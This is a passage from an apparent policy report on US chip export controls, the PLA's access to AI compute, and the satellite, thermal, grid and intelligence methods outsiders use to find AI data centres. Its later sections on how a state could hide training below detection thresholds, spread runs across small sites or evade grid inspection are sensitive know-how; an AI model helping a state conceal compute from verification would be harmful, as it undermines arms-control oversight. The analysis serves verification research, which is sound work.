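Other analysts in the same article expected the controls to matter later. Andrei Chang of *Kanwa Asian Defence* magazine predicted no effect on the PLA's equipment for two or three years, because Beijing had stockpiled many imported chips and tools. After that he expected trouble, because armed forces have to replace chips often and Chinese factories depended on foreign machines. The three years ended in October 2026. No public evidence shows that the PLA has delayed a weapon for lack of AI chips, but it would have good reason to hide such a delay.

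Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, draws a similar distinction. US intelligence agencies believe Xi Jinping has told the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by 2027. Kavanagh says export controls won't stop technologies on track for that date, and that they are probably aimed mainly at technologies that would be ready in 2035. That is a reasonable aim for controls on frontier compute, but by 2035 China may be making far more of its own chips.

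### Dependence on American chips

Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and that China doesn't need Nvidia to build its military. Production estimates support his claim that China doesn't need Nvidia. The estimates that Feith cites put Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100s, which on paper is 15 to 40 times what the medium run in the table needs. Epoch AI's higher estimate makes it 88 times. But purchasing records show that PLA units keep asking for American chips, which contradicts his suggestion that the PLA is unwilling to use them. Huang also has a commercial interest in selling to China.

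His broader argument is that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant and give up the chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Rhodium Group describes this argument as common among opponents of tighter controls. There is some truth in it. In November 2026, Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* described companies responding to the latest rule by forming domestic partnerships and developing more of their own technology. Industry insiders also told the outlet that the rule could disrupt supply in the short term.

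Bresnick replies that China will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does, because it knows the United States could cut off its chip supply at any time. Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. According to FDD (2025), China's internet regulator ordered large internet companies in September 2025 to stop buying Nvidia processors. It is hard for the United States to make China dependent on American chips while Beijing is keeping them out. Bresnick concludes that the controls are a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time, and he doesn't expect them to damage all of the PLA's AI plans.

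Sun (2026) raises a different objection in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*. When companies can't buy foreign chips, they depend more on Chinese compute, and the state influences its price through subsidies. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40 per cent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 per cent if it doesn't. Hangzhou has offered 30 and 20 per cent. Once a company has adapted its software to the subsidised chips, switching to others is expensive, so it has more reason to do what the government wants.

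Sun writes about the state's influence in general and doesn't discuss the PLA's access to compute. But if he is right, the controls affect both terms on the right-hand side of the condition. They reduce China's total compute and make it easier for the government to reserve a larger share for the PLA. If the total fell by half and the PLA's share doubled, the PLA would have as much compute as before, and civilian users would lose more than half of theirs.

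The subsidies seem too small to have that effect alone. In either city, a company that spends 10 million yuan on compute gains only 1 million more by choosing Chinese chips. Chinese internet companies have continued to rent Nvidia chips abroad and to order Nvidia's graphics cards, so they are far from fully dependent on the state. Beijing also had strong powers over these companies before the controls. Any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has to register its service with the government, and the application includes a security report of more than 100 pages. Sun says his argument would fail if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models. He thinks this hasn't happened, because frontier training takes only a fraction of the country's compute.

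### The compute gap

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives the controls more credit. In its November 2026 annual report, the commission calls the compute gap between the US and China substantial and attributes it largely to export controls, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026).

This is probably correct for most of the period since 2022. In one scenario from the previous section, exports of 3 million H200s would have more than doubled China's stock, and Chinese companies could have afforded many of them. But American companies would still have had more compute, because they spend more. Beijing has also contributed to the gap in 2026 by choosing to leave licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

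Rhodium Group estimates how much policy could still change the gap between American and Chinese compute. In its looser scenario, Washington makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud companies. In its tighter scenario, Washington strictly enforces the rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use at home and abroad.

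| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In these results, China's own chip production matters about as much as American policy. If that production grows rapidly, even the tighter controls leave only a fivefold gap, the same as looser controls with slow growth. That makes the limits on memory and chipmaking machines at least as important as those on finished chips.

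A large compute gap makes it much harder for China to deploy AI on a vast scale or train a frontier model for the PLA, but it does almost nothing to stop a PLA laboratory from fine-tuning DeepSeek. The largest difference in the table is between 5 and 17. If American compute is the same in both cases, tighter controls leave China with less than a third of the compute it would otherwise have. If today's stock were cut by that proportion, the medium run would need about 1 per cent of what remained, up from 0.3 per cent, and the government could still easily reserve that much. The frontier run would need over 70 per cent, up from 21 per cent, which the government almost certainly could not reserve. The million agents would need about 17 per cent.

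### What evidence would settle the dispute

Delivery data would be the most useful evidence of whether the controls keep chips from the military. If military buyers fail to get chips more often than civilian buyers do, or wait longer and pay more, the controls are hurting them. If they get Nvidia chips at the ordinary market price within a few weeks, the controls aren't keeping chips from them. If Huawei's chips make up a rising share of completed orders, that would support Huang's view that the PLA can manage without American ones, as long as the same units aren't also cutting back their projects.

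The important evidence on this condition is how Beijing divides scarce compute. An order that moved capacity from a company such as Alibaba to the PLA would show that the government is willing to put military needs ahead of civilian ones. If the PLA sought smaller models or fewer users in its tenders because chips were scarce, that would suggest that the government is unwilling to do this, or that military units can't get access to the compute it has reserved.

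Whether delays at AI laboratories slow the PLA depends on which model versions the PLA runs. If its systems use models released a month or two earlier, a delay at DeepSeek soon delays the military too. If they still use models from 2025, adoption is the bottleneck, and McFaul and Bresnick's inference is weak for now.

The November rule on remote access will test the Commission's view that compute controls matter. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, and many of the data centres they use will need licences by mid-February 2027. If the government refuses the licences and Chinese models fall further behind over the following year, the Commission's view will look stronger. If the lag instead stays at about three months, distillation, efficient methods and domestic chips are probably making up for the lost capacity. The result will be much harder to interpret if defences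 against distillation also tighten in the same months.

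## How can outsiders find a large training site?

Outsiders usually find a large AI data centre by following a lead, such as a news story or a building permit, to a satellite image. Epoch AI has located sites holding nearly half of the world's AI compute this way, most of them in the United States. The same methods work less well in China because fewer records are public. At a closed military base, they can reveal a big installation that uses a lot of power, but often not its purpose.

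In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own ways of observing another state without its help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to AI and includes customs and financial records, energy data and whistleblowers as well as satellites. None of these methods detects training directly, so analysts have to infer it from buildings, heat, electricity or the movement of chips.

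### Optical satellite images

An optical satellite records reflected sunlight, so its images show the outside of a building in daylight and clear weather. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

Cooling is the most useful clue because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Cooling towers have a few fans, each up to several metres across, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans. Backup generators are narrow boxes in rows beside the building, with no fans on top. An American substation usually looks like a grey slab covered in electrical equipment. Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings with cables coming out, so an analyst who knows only American sites could miss them.

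The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide by an imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's survey. It says most of these features are recognisable when each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground or less, but recognising the fans on a chiller requires 30 centimetres or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres per pixel, which is enough to see land clearing.

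Repeated images are especially useful for tracking construction. In April 2025 the data centre company Khazna announced that it had finished the steel structures of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from that month showed that builders had not yet laid all the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show how many rows of computers a hall will hold.

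Construction also gives outsiders time to notice a site. At Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, it took 15 months.

Analysts use small details to judge whether a finished building is operating. Many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured streaks in the picture. Epoch AI saw such streaks at Horinger, and water vapour above some of the towers. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* reports that some chillers at a site in Hebei province had snow in their fan openings in December 2025. Warm air would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably off.

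An optical image can't show which chips are inside, or whether there are any. Some buildings also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 megawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

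### Searching a whole country

Checking a suspected site is much easier than finding an unknown one. After The New York Times reported that a group of Amazon data centres was in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found them by searching the county for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists concludes in its guide that optical images aren't well suited to finding unknown data centres, because many of the buildings look too ordinary.

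Software could make such a search practical. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies satellite images of buildings as data centres or not. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the program recognised every test site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Cooling probably explains the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten note that large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have such towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

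The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small test, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as a demonstration rather than a limit on what detection can do. Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising known data centres. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million large buildings would produce about a thousand false alarms, and analysts would have to check each one by other means.

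The frontier run in the previous section is far above a 10-megawatt limit, and the medium run, at about 13 megawatts, is only just above it. No satellite could pick out the fine-tuning job, which draws 21 kilowatts.

### Thermal images

A thermal satellite measures the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it can show which equipment is working, day or night. The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company, at 3.5 metres per pixel. That is too coarse to count fans but fine enough to separate one group of chillers from another.

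In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal picture of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. Only some of the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were warm, which indicated that parts of the site were dormant. The picture was probably about two years old, although the company presents it as a near-real-time view, because it must have come from SatVu's first satellite, which stopped working in December 2023. A replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026.

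SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says that thermal images can show the moment a data centre starts up, often days or weeks before an announcement. This is plausible, because a building full of working chips gives off much more heat than an empty one. But the article is marketing for investors and doesn't report a test against known start dates. It also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", although clouds block thermal infrared.

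One thermal picture covers 16 square kilometres, so photographing all of China once would take about 600,000 pictures. The method therefore suits repeated checks of a known place. SatVu hopes to check more often with a group of satellites that could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK.

Analysts have already used thermal images to infer activity at a closed state site. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes an experiment in which they combined thermal and optical images and concluded that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably running again. Heat was useful evidence because a reactor has few other reasons to be hot. But a data centre produces the same kind of heat whether it trains models, answers users' questions or, as at Rockdale, mines bitcoin, so heat alone can't identify a training site.

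### Power and construction records

American companies have to apply for permits before they build, and the applications often contain better information than an image. A data centre needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and how much power each supplies. Some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on total power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

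Permits describe plans, so analysts check them against images. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35.

Chinese authorities publish less, but their records are still useful. In September 2026 a local government announced that it had completed a filing for another building at Horinger, which helped Epoch AI estimate that the building would start running in December. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of projects that local authorities had approved, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The companies behind them planned to install more than 115,000 chips that the United States did not allow them to buy. An approval proves that a company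 wanted to build there, but it doesn't prove that the company obtained the chips.

Electricity records would be more direct, because a data centre draws a large, steady load. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could get another country's grid data through espionage, or use devices that measure activity on the grid. The state could then roughly estimate how much computation a site performs from the total energy it uses.

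But many other customers use large amounts of power around the clock, including smelters, paper mills and chip factories. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Load data can therefore give analysts a list of candidate sites, which they still have to check against images. A site with its own power plant might not appear in the grid data at all.

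### What the surveys have found

Epoch AI's survey covered about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide when it launched in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it covered 44 per cent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In late November it listed 99 sites, whose computers could draw 15,700 megawatts in total. On 3 December it covered 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

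Coverage therefore tripled in about a year with commercial images and public documents, which suggests that the original 15 per cent was limited by how many sites a small team had had time to study, rather than by how many it was possible to find. The survey concentrates on the largest sites and mostly includes those that began operating in 2024 or later, so some of the missing compute is in older or smaller data centres. Nearly all of these companies wanted customers, investors or local officials to know what they were building, so the 46 per cent should not be read as a detection rate for secret sites.

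The table shows three Chinese sites from the survey, with two American ones for comparison. "IT power" is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. The last column is calculated for 90 days of training at 40 per cent utilisation, the same assumptions as in earlier sections.

| Site | Likely chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Possible training in 90 days |
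|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Google, Omaha | Google TPUs | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Recent Nvidia chips | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

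The three Chinese sites hold 236,000 H100-equivalents, or about 8 per cent of the roughly 3 million in China. Outsiders can find some of the country's largest AI data centres and date each building to within a few months.

Outsiders know much less about who uses these sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips, but marks both as speculative. VNET, which runs the campus, has said only that the campus is for large language models and handles training-related requests. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often can't tell which AI company rents a particular building.

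### From an image to training compute

An image of one building at Google's Omaha site shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Analysts can estimate the towers' capacity from these details using a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model gives a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. The water flow listed in a permit implies 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions, which is within 1 per cent of the estimate from the image alone.

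If an analyst finds seven identical cooling towers on an unmarked building in China, the next step is to estimate the computers' power use from the towers' cooling capacity. Some of the heat comes from power supplies and lighting, so Epoch AI divides the capacity by an overhead factor that depends on the site and is 1.2 in the example.

The analyst then has to assume which chip the site uses. Epoch AI's figures for Ulanqab imply that each Ascend 910C needs about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the server and network. A 910C has 77% of an H100's rated computing power.

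| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 7 towers × 30 MW | 210 MW |
| IT power | 210 MW ÷ 1.2 | 175 MW |
| Number of chips | 175 MW ÷ 1.4 kW | 125,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Computing power | 125,000 × 0.77 | 96,000 H100-equivalents |
| Training in 90 days | 96,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Matching the largest training runs of mid-2026 (2 × 10²⁷ FLOP) would take about seven such buildings working together for 90 days, or one building working for 20 months.

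The power estimate is fairly reliable. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 2.1 to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP here. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another source, the results were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value. But it had adjusted the model to fit those references, so this isn't an independent test.

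The type of chip matters more. If the building held H20s, like Alibaba's in Zhangbei, the same 175 megawatts would power about 33,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, it would power 207,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The image doesn't show which chips are inside, so it leaves a sixfold uncertainty.

The towers also show only how much heat the site can remove. The racks may be partly empty, and Epoch AI allows for this at Horinger, where the reported occupancy in the surrounding district is about 76 per cent. The final figure is therefore closer to what the building could train in three months if it were full and did nothing else. Establishing whether it trains anything requires evidence about the computation itself.

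### Tracing chips from maker to owner

Sales data help analysts estimate which chips are in a building, which images can't show. If analysts know which chips a company bought, and when, they can guess what it installed in a building that opened a few months later. Epoch AI does this routinely, assuming that chips take about three months to get from the seller to a working data centre.

According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI uses chipmakers' reported revenue to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from these data that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a named owner. (The figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million belong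 to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to everyone else, mostly smaller cloud companies.

The named owners behind the 78 per cent success rate are large American companies. Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers into a single category, and its main count leaves out smuggled chips, so the method is least informative about China, the country the export controls are aimed at. Epoch AI also doesn't track which country a chip is in, let alone which building.

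A mismatch between two countries' customs records can indicate that chips entered a country, and perhaps by what route, but not where they went afterward. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records don't cover chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

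Wasil and colleagues also suggest monitoring payments, as banks already do for money laundering. A bank could flag an unusually large purchase of AI hardware, and investigators could compare it with customs data. Shell companies make this harder. The PLA can also pay a Chinese supplier through Chinese banks, which have no reason to report the payment to Washington. The PLA's published tenders only partly make up for the missing bank reports.

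### Human and signals intelligence

An engineer, a construction worker or an employee of a chip supplier may know who a building's customer is and what its computers do, and could tell outsiders. Wasil and colleagues propose offering such people rewards, legal protection and secure channels. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. The commission can protect a banker in the United States, but a Chinese engineer who reported a military project to a foreign government would risk prosecution for espionage, and perhaps execution.

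Signals intelligence means intercepting communications and other electronic emissions. In principle it could pick up an order for chillers, a contractor's complaint about late deliveries or messages between a laboratory and a military customer. It is especially useful for identifying who uses a site, which images rarely show.

Almost no public results show how well either method works. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a site signals intelligence could find, and they warn that an adversary can suppress the signals this method depends on. Governments have released little about AI, and what they have released, such as the House committees' account of PLA visits to Zhipu, gives few details.

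Nuclear history suggests that intelligence agencies can find hidden sites much better than the public record indicates. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said they had known about the site for several years but waited for clearer evidence, because at an early stage it could have had a number of uses. They didn't publish their sources, so outsiders can't tell how much of the information came from satellites and how much from people or intercepts.

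### Military sites

Several of these methods work much less well at a military site. The armed forces don't have to publish building permits or announce a new data centre to investors, and they can keep visitors and drones away. An outside analyst would have no press report like the one that led Epoch AI to Madison County, or permit like the one that confirmed its estimate for Omaha.

A base may also use a lot of power already. Shipyards, wind tunnels, radar stations and older supercomputers all need substations and cooling. Ten more megawatts would stand out at an isolated barracks but might go unnoticed at a naval shipyard. An analyst with pictures from before and after construction could look for new transformers and chillers, if the builders put them outdoors.

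Underground construction hides the computer hall, so an analyst can't measure its floor area or count the rows of racks. The hall still needs power and cooling, though, and excavated soil, tunnel entrances, ventilation shafts and new power lines may be visible. How much a state can hide by going underground or sending its heat elsewhere is a separate question.

A complex near Beijing illustrates the difficulty. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military installation about 30 kilometres south-west of the capital. Satellite images showed a construction site of roughly 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres) with deep pits. Military experts believed the pits would hold hardened bunkers to protect China's leaders in a war, and US officials expected the complex to become the world's largest military command centre.

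The images of the Beijing complex are good evidence of its size, its location and the extent of the digging, but they don't establish whether it will contain AI chips. Its size doesn't settle the question, because an AI data centre takes up so little space. Khazna's 100-megawatt site in Ajman covers 0.1 square kilometres, less than 2 per cent of the complex's area, so the complex could have a data centre that big in one corner or none at all.

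If later images showed a power supply of only a few megawatts, the complex couldn't contain a large training cluster. A supply of several hundred megawatts would be much more suspicious, though bunkers for thousands of people also need power for ventilation, lighting and communications. Thermal images could show whether the cooling equipment ran at a steady high load day and night, as it would for a busy data centre.

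Even proof that a site holds a large AI cluster wouldn't show what the cluster is used for. By the previous section's arithmetic, providing planning aids to all of the PLA's troops from servers on closed networks could take about 86,000 H100s, which would draw some 110 megawatts. A command centre is a natural place for some of those servers, and from above they would look much like a cluster for training models.

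The PLA also has little need to put a training cluster on a base, because it can rent computing time from companies. If it trained a large model at a commercial data centre, outsiders might have watched the centre being built and have a good estimate of its power, but not know that the military was a customer.

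## How much computing power could a state keep hidden?

Hidden compute means AI chips whose existence or location outsiders don't know. A state could probably hide 1,000 H100-equivalents without much effort, because a site that small looks like many ordinary buildings. Sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are much harder to hide, but outsiders can't be sure that a determined state has no such site. Adapting a language model to military documents takes only sixteen chips, so the uncertainty is mainly about larger training runs.

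### How detection weakens as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of four sizes and ask what would distinguish each from nearby buildings. The table summarises their answers, with power calculated at 1.3 kilowatts per H100 as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | If nobody hides it | If the state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Findable | Difficult to hide, but outsiders can't rule it out |
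| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on so small a building | Mostly findable | Outsiders can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Hard to find | Outsiders would probably miss it |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Not distinguishable from outside | Not distinguishable from outside |

The smaller a computing site is, the more buildings resemble it. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings have air conditioning like that of a 100-chip site. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, two researchers on AI infrastructure, that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Analysts could check every data centre above 10 megawatts, but there are too many above 0.1 megawatts to check them all, and millions of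 other businesses use as much electricity as the smallest of these.

Other sources of information also get worse. A small site needs fewer workers and attracts less press coverage, so fewer people could reveal it.

The figure of 10,000 rests on one open study, Clymer's test of satellite-image software, so outsiders may be able to find smaller sites, especially if they work for intelligence agencies. But Clymer tested the software on data centres that nobody was hiding, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment needs more research. Their conclusion about sites of 10,000 to 100,000 therefore means only that nobody can rule them out, and isn't evidence that any state has built one.

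### More efficient chips

The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection is a limit on heat, so the amount of compute below it depends on the chips.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives power ratings for several Nvidia servers. The figure for Huawei's Ascend 910C at Ulanqab is 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. None of these figures includes power for cooling the building.

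| Chip | Power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents at 10 MW | Power for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.8 kW | 5,500 | 18 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.3 kW | 7,800 | 13 MW |
| Nvidia B200, air-cooled | 0.8 kW | 12,600 | 8 MW |
| Nvidia GB200, liquid-cooled | 0.66 kW | 15,000 | 7 MW |

The figures for the two newer Nvidia chips come from a footnote, and Parshall says that AI wrote most of the footnotes. They are plausible, though, because Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, which uses recent Nvidia chips, works out at 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Huawei figure may be too favourable, because it uses the 910C's specified performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that the chip achieved 60 per cent of an H100's performance in practice. At that level, a 10-megawatt site would hold only about 4,300 H100-equivalents.

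A training run close to the size of Llama 3.1's takes 10,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. A site for that run would draw less than 10 megawatts with recent Nvidia chips, but nearly 20 megawatts with Huawei's. Export controls that keep the newest chips out of China therefore also make a Chinese training site easier to detect, though debates about the controls rarely mention this. Smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB200, would remove this effect.

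A frontier run would far exceed the limit with any of these chips. Matching the largest runs of mid-2026 in 90 days would take 640,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 420 megawatts with GB200s and over 1,100 megawatts with 910Cs.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for three years, a 10-megawatt site with new chips would have about four times as much computing power as one does today. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 64- to 125-fold if it kept to the four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI found. The model a state could train below the limit would therefore improve but fall further behind the frontier.

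Better training methods also help the hidden site. Parshall uses an estimate that, at today's pace, they roughly triple what a developer gets from a given amount of compute each year. Together with better chips, they would make a 10-megawatt site nearly five times as useful each year.

### Training across many small sites

A developer can also divide one training run among many sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their planned changes to the model after every batch of data, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on many batches. The sites then exchange and combine their accumulated changes and continue training. This takes much less communication, so the sites can be far apart.

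Memory is the main constraint, because every site has to hold the complete model, and sixteen H100s have only enough memory to train a model with about 80 billion parameters. A smaller model can match a larger one only if it trains on much more data, which takes more computation.

Parshall estimated the effect of the memory limit with a simulator by Robi Rahman, another compute governance researcher. For a two-year run, the limit raises the number of sixteen-chip sites from 131 to 298 at 10²⁶ FLOP, and from 1,313 to 33,838 at 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest network would have about 540,000 chips and, at 26 kilowatts per site, use about 880 megawatts. A single building with around 20,000 H100s could do the same work in the same time. Parshall finds that splitting the run adds little computation when memory isn't a constraint, but nobody has measured the overhead at frontier scale.

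These figures assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic in the earlier calculations. They also assume that the developer is willing to wait two years. A run that takes too long is a waste, because a later one with better chips and methods will overtake it. Parshall uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

**longest useful run = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)**

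The three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. Under an international agreement that slowed progress, they might add up to 0.49, which gives a run of about two years. At today's rates they add up to 2.67, which gives four and a half months. A state outside any agreement would therefore need more than five times as many chips to do the same training in that time, or over 100,000 for 10²⁷ FLOP. A military that only wanted a specific capability might accept a slower run.

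The largest successful decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If the frontier is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, that is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek V3 was trained with. A government with its own fibre-optic network and several thousand good chips could presumably manage a larger run.

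More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If a state divided the frontier run among 10-megawatt sites, it would need more than 80 with H100s or about 115 with Ascend 910Cs. If each site independently had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, outsiders would have about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁸³) of finding at least one of 83 sites. But finding one wouldn't prove that it belonged to a larger network.

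### Finding small sites from grid data

Satellites can't pick out a sixteen-chip site, but an electricity company might. Parshall studied sites of that size because a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would let clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents go unregistered. Each chip uses about 1 kilowatt in practice, including its share of the server, and cooling adds about 60 per cent. The site therefore draws around 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. (The earlier figure of 21 kilowatts allowed less for cooling.)

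That is far too much for a home to use unnoticed. For businesses, the pattern of electricity use is more revealing than the amount. Most close at night, so their average load is about half of their peak, while a training site runs at nearly the same level around the clock. Parshall checked measurements from 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts. Only six of them typically had an average above 90 per cent of their peak. An inspector could visit the few buildings with such steady use.

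Electricity companies can also look for a site from further up the grid. A typical American feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood, has a peak load of about 6.5 megawatts across three wires. One sixteen-chip site accounts for about 1 per cent of the peak load on one of those wires. When the site switches on, the load jumps by 26 kilowatts. Other customers' equipment causes larger jumps during the day, but at night the site's jump is seven to eight times the background noise, at least on a substation meter with a load of about 1 megawatt.

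With meters at several levels, an electricity company can subtract what its customers' meters record from what the feeder delivers. The difference should be small, so a large one suggests an unmetered load. BC Hydro, the public electricity company in British Columbia, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 97 megawatts. The theft was spread over some 4,000 places that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each, about the same as a sixteen-chip site. The company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. The method might not help an AI inspector, because a training site that pays for its electricity would leave no such gap.

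Grid data can't directly reveal a site that shares a meter with a much larger electricity user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States could host a sixteen-chip site in this way and calculates how many an inspector would have to visit at random. If a run uses *k* sites among *N* possible hosts, the number of visits needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is approximately:

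**visits = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))**

For 131 sites among 235,000 hosts, this comes to about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year over two years. The table shows results for three sizes of run when memory isn't a constraint. The last column is for operators who choose the arrangement hardest for the inspector.

| Training run | Sixteen-chip sites | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
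| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

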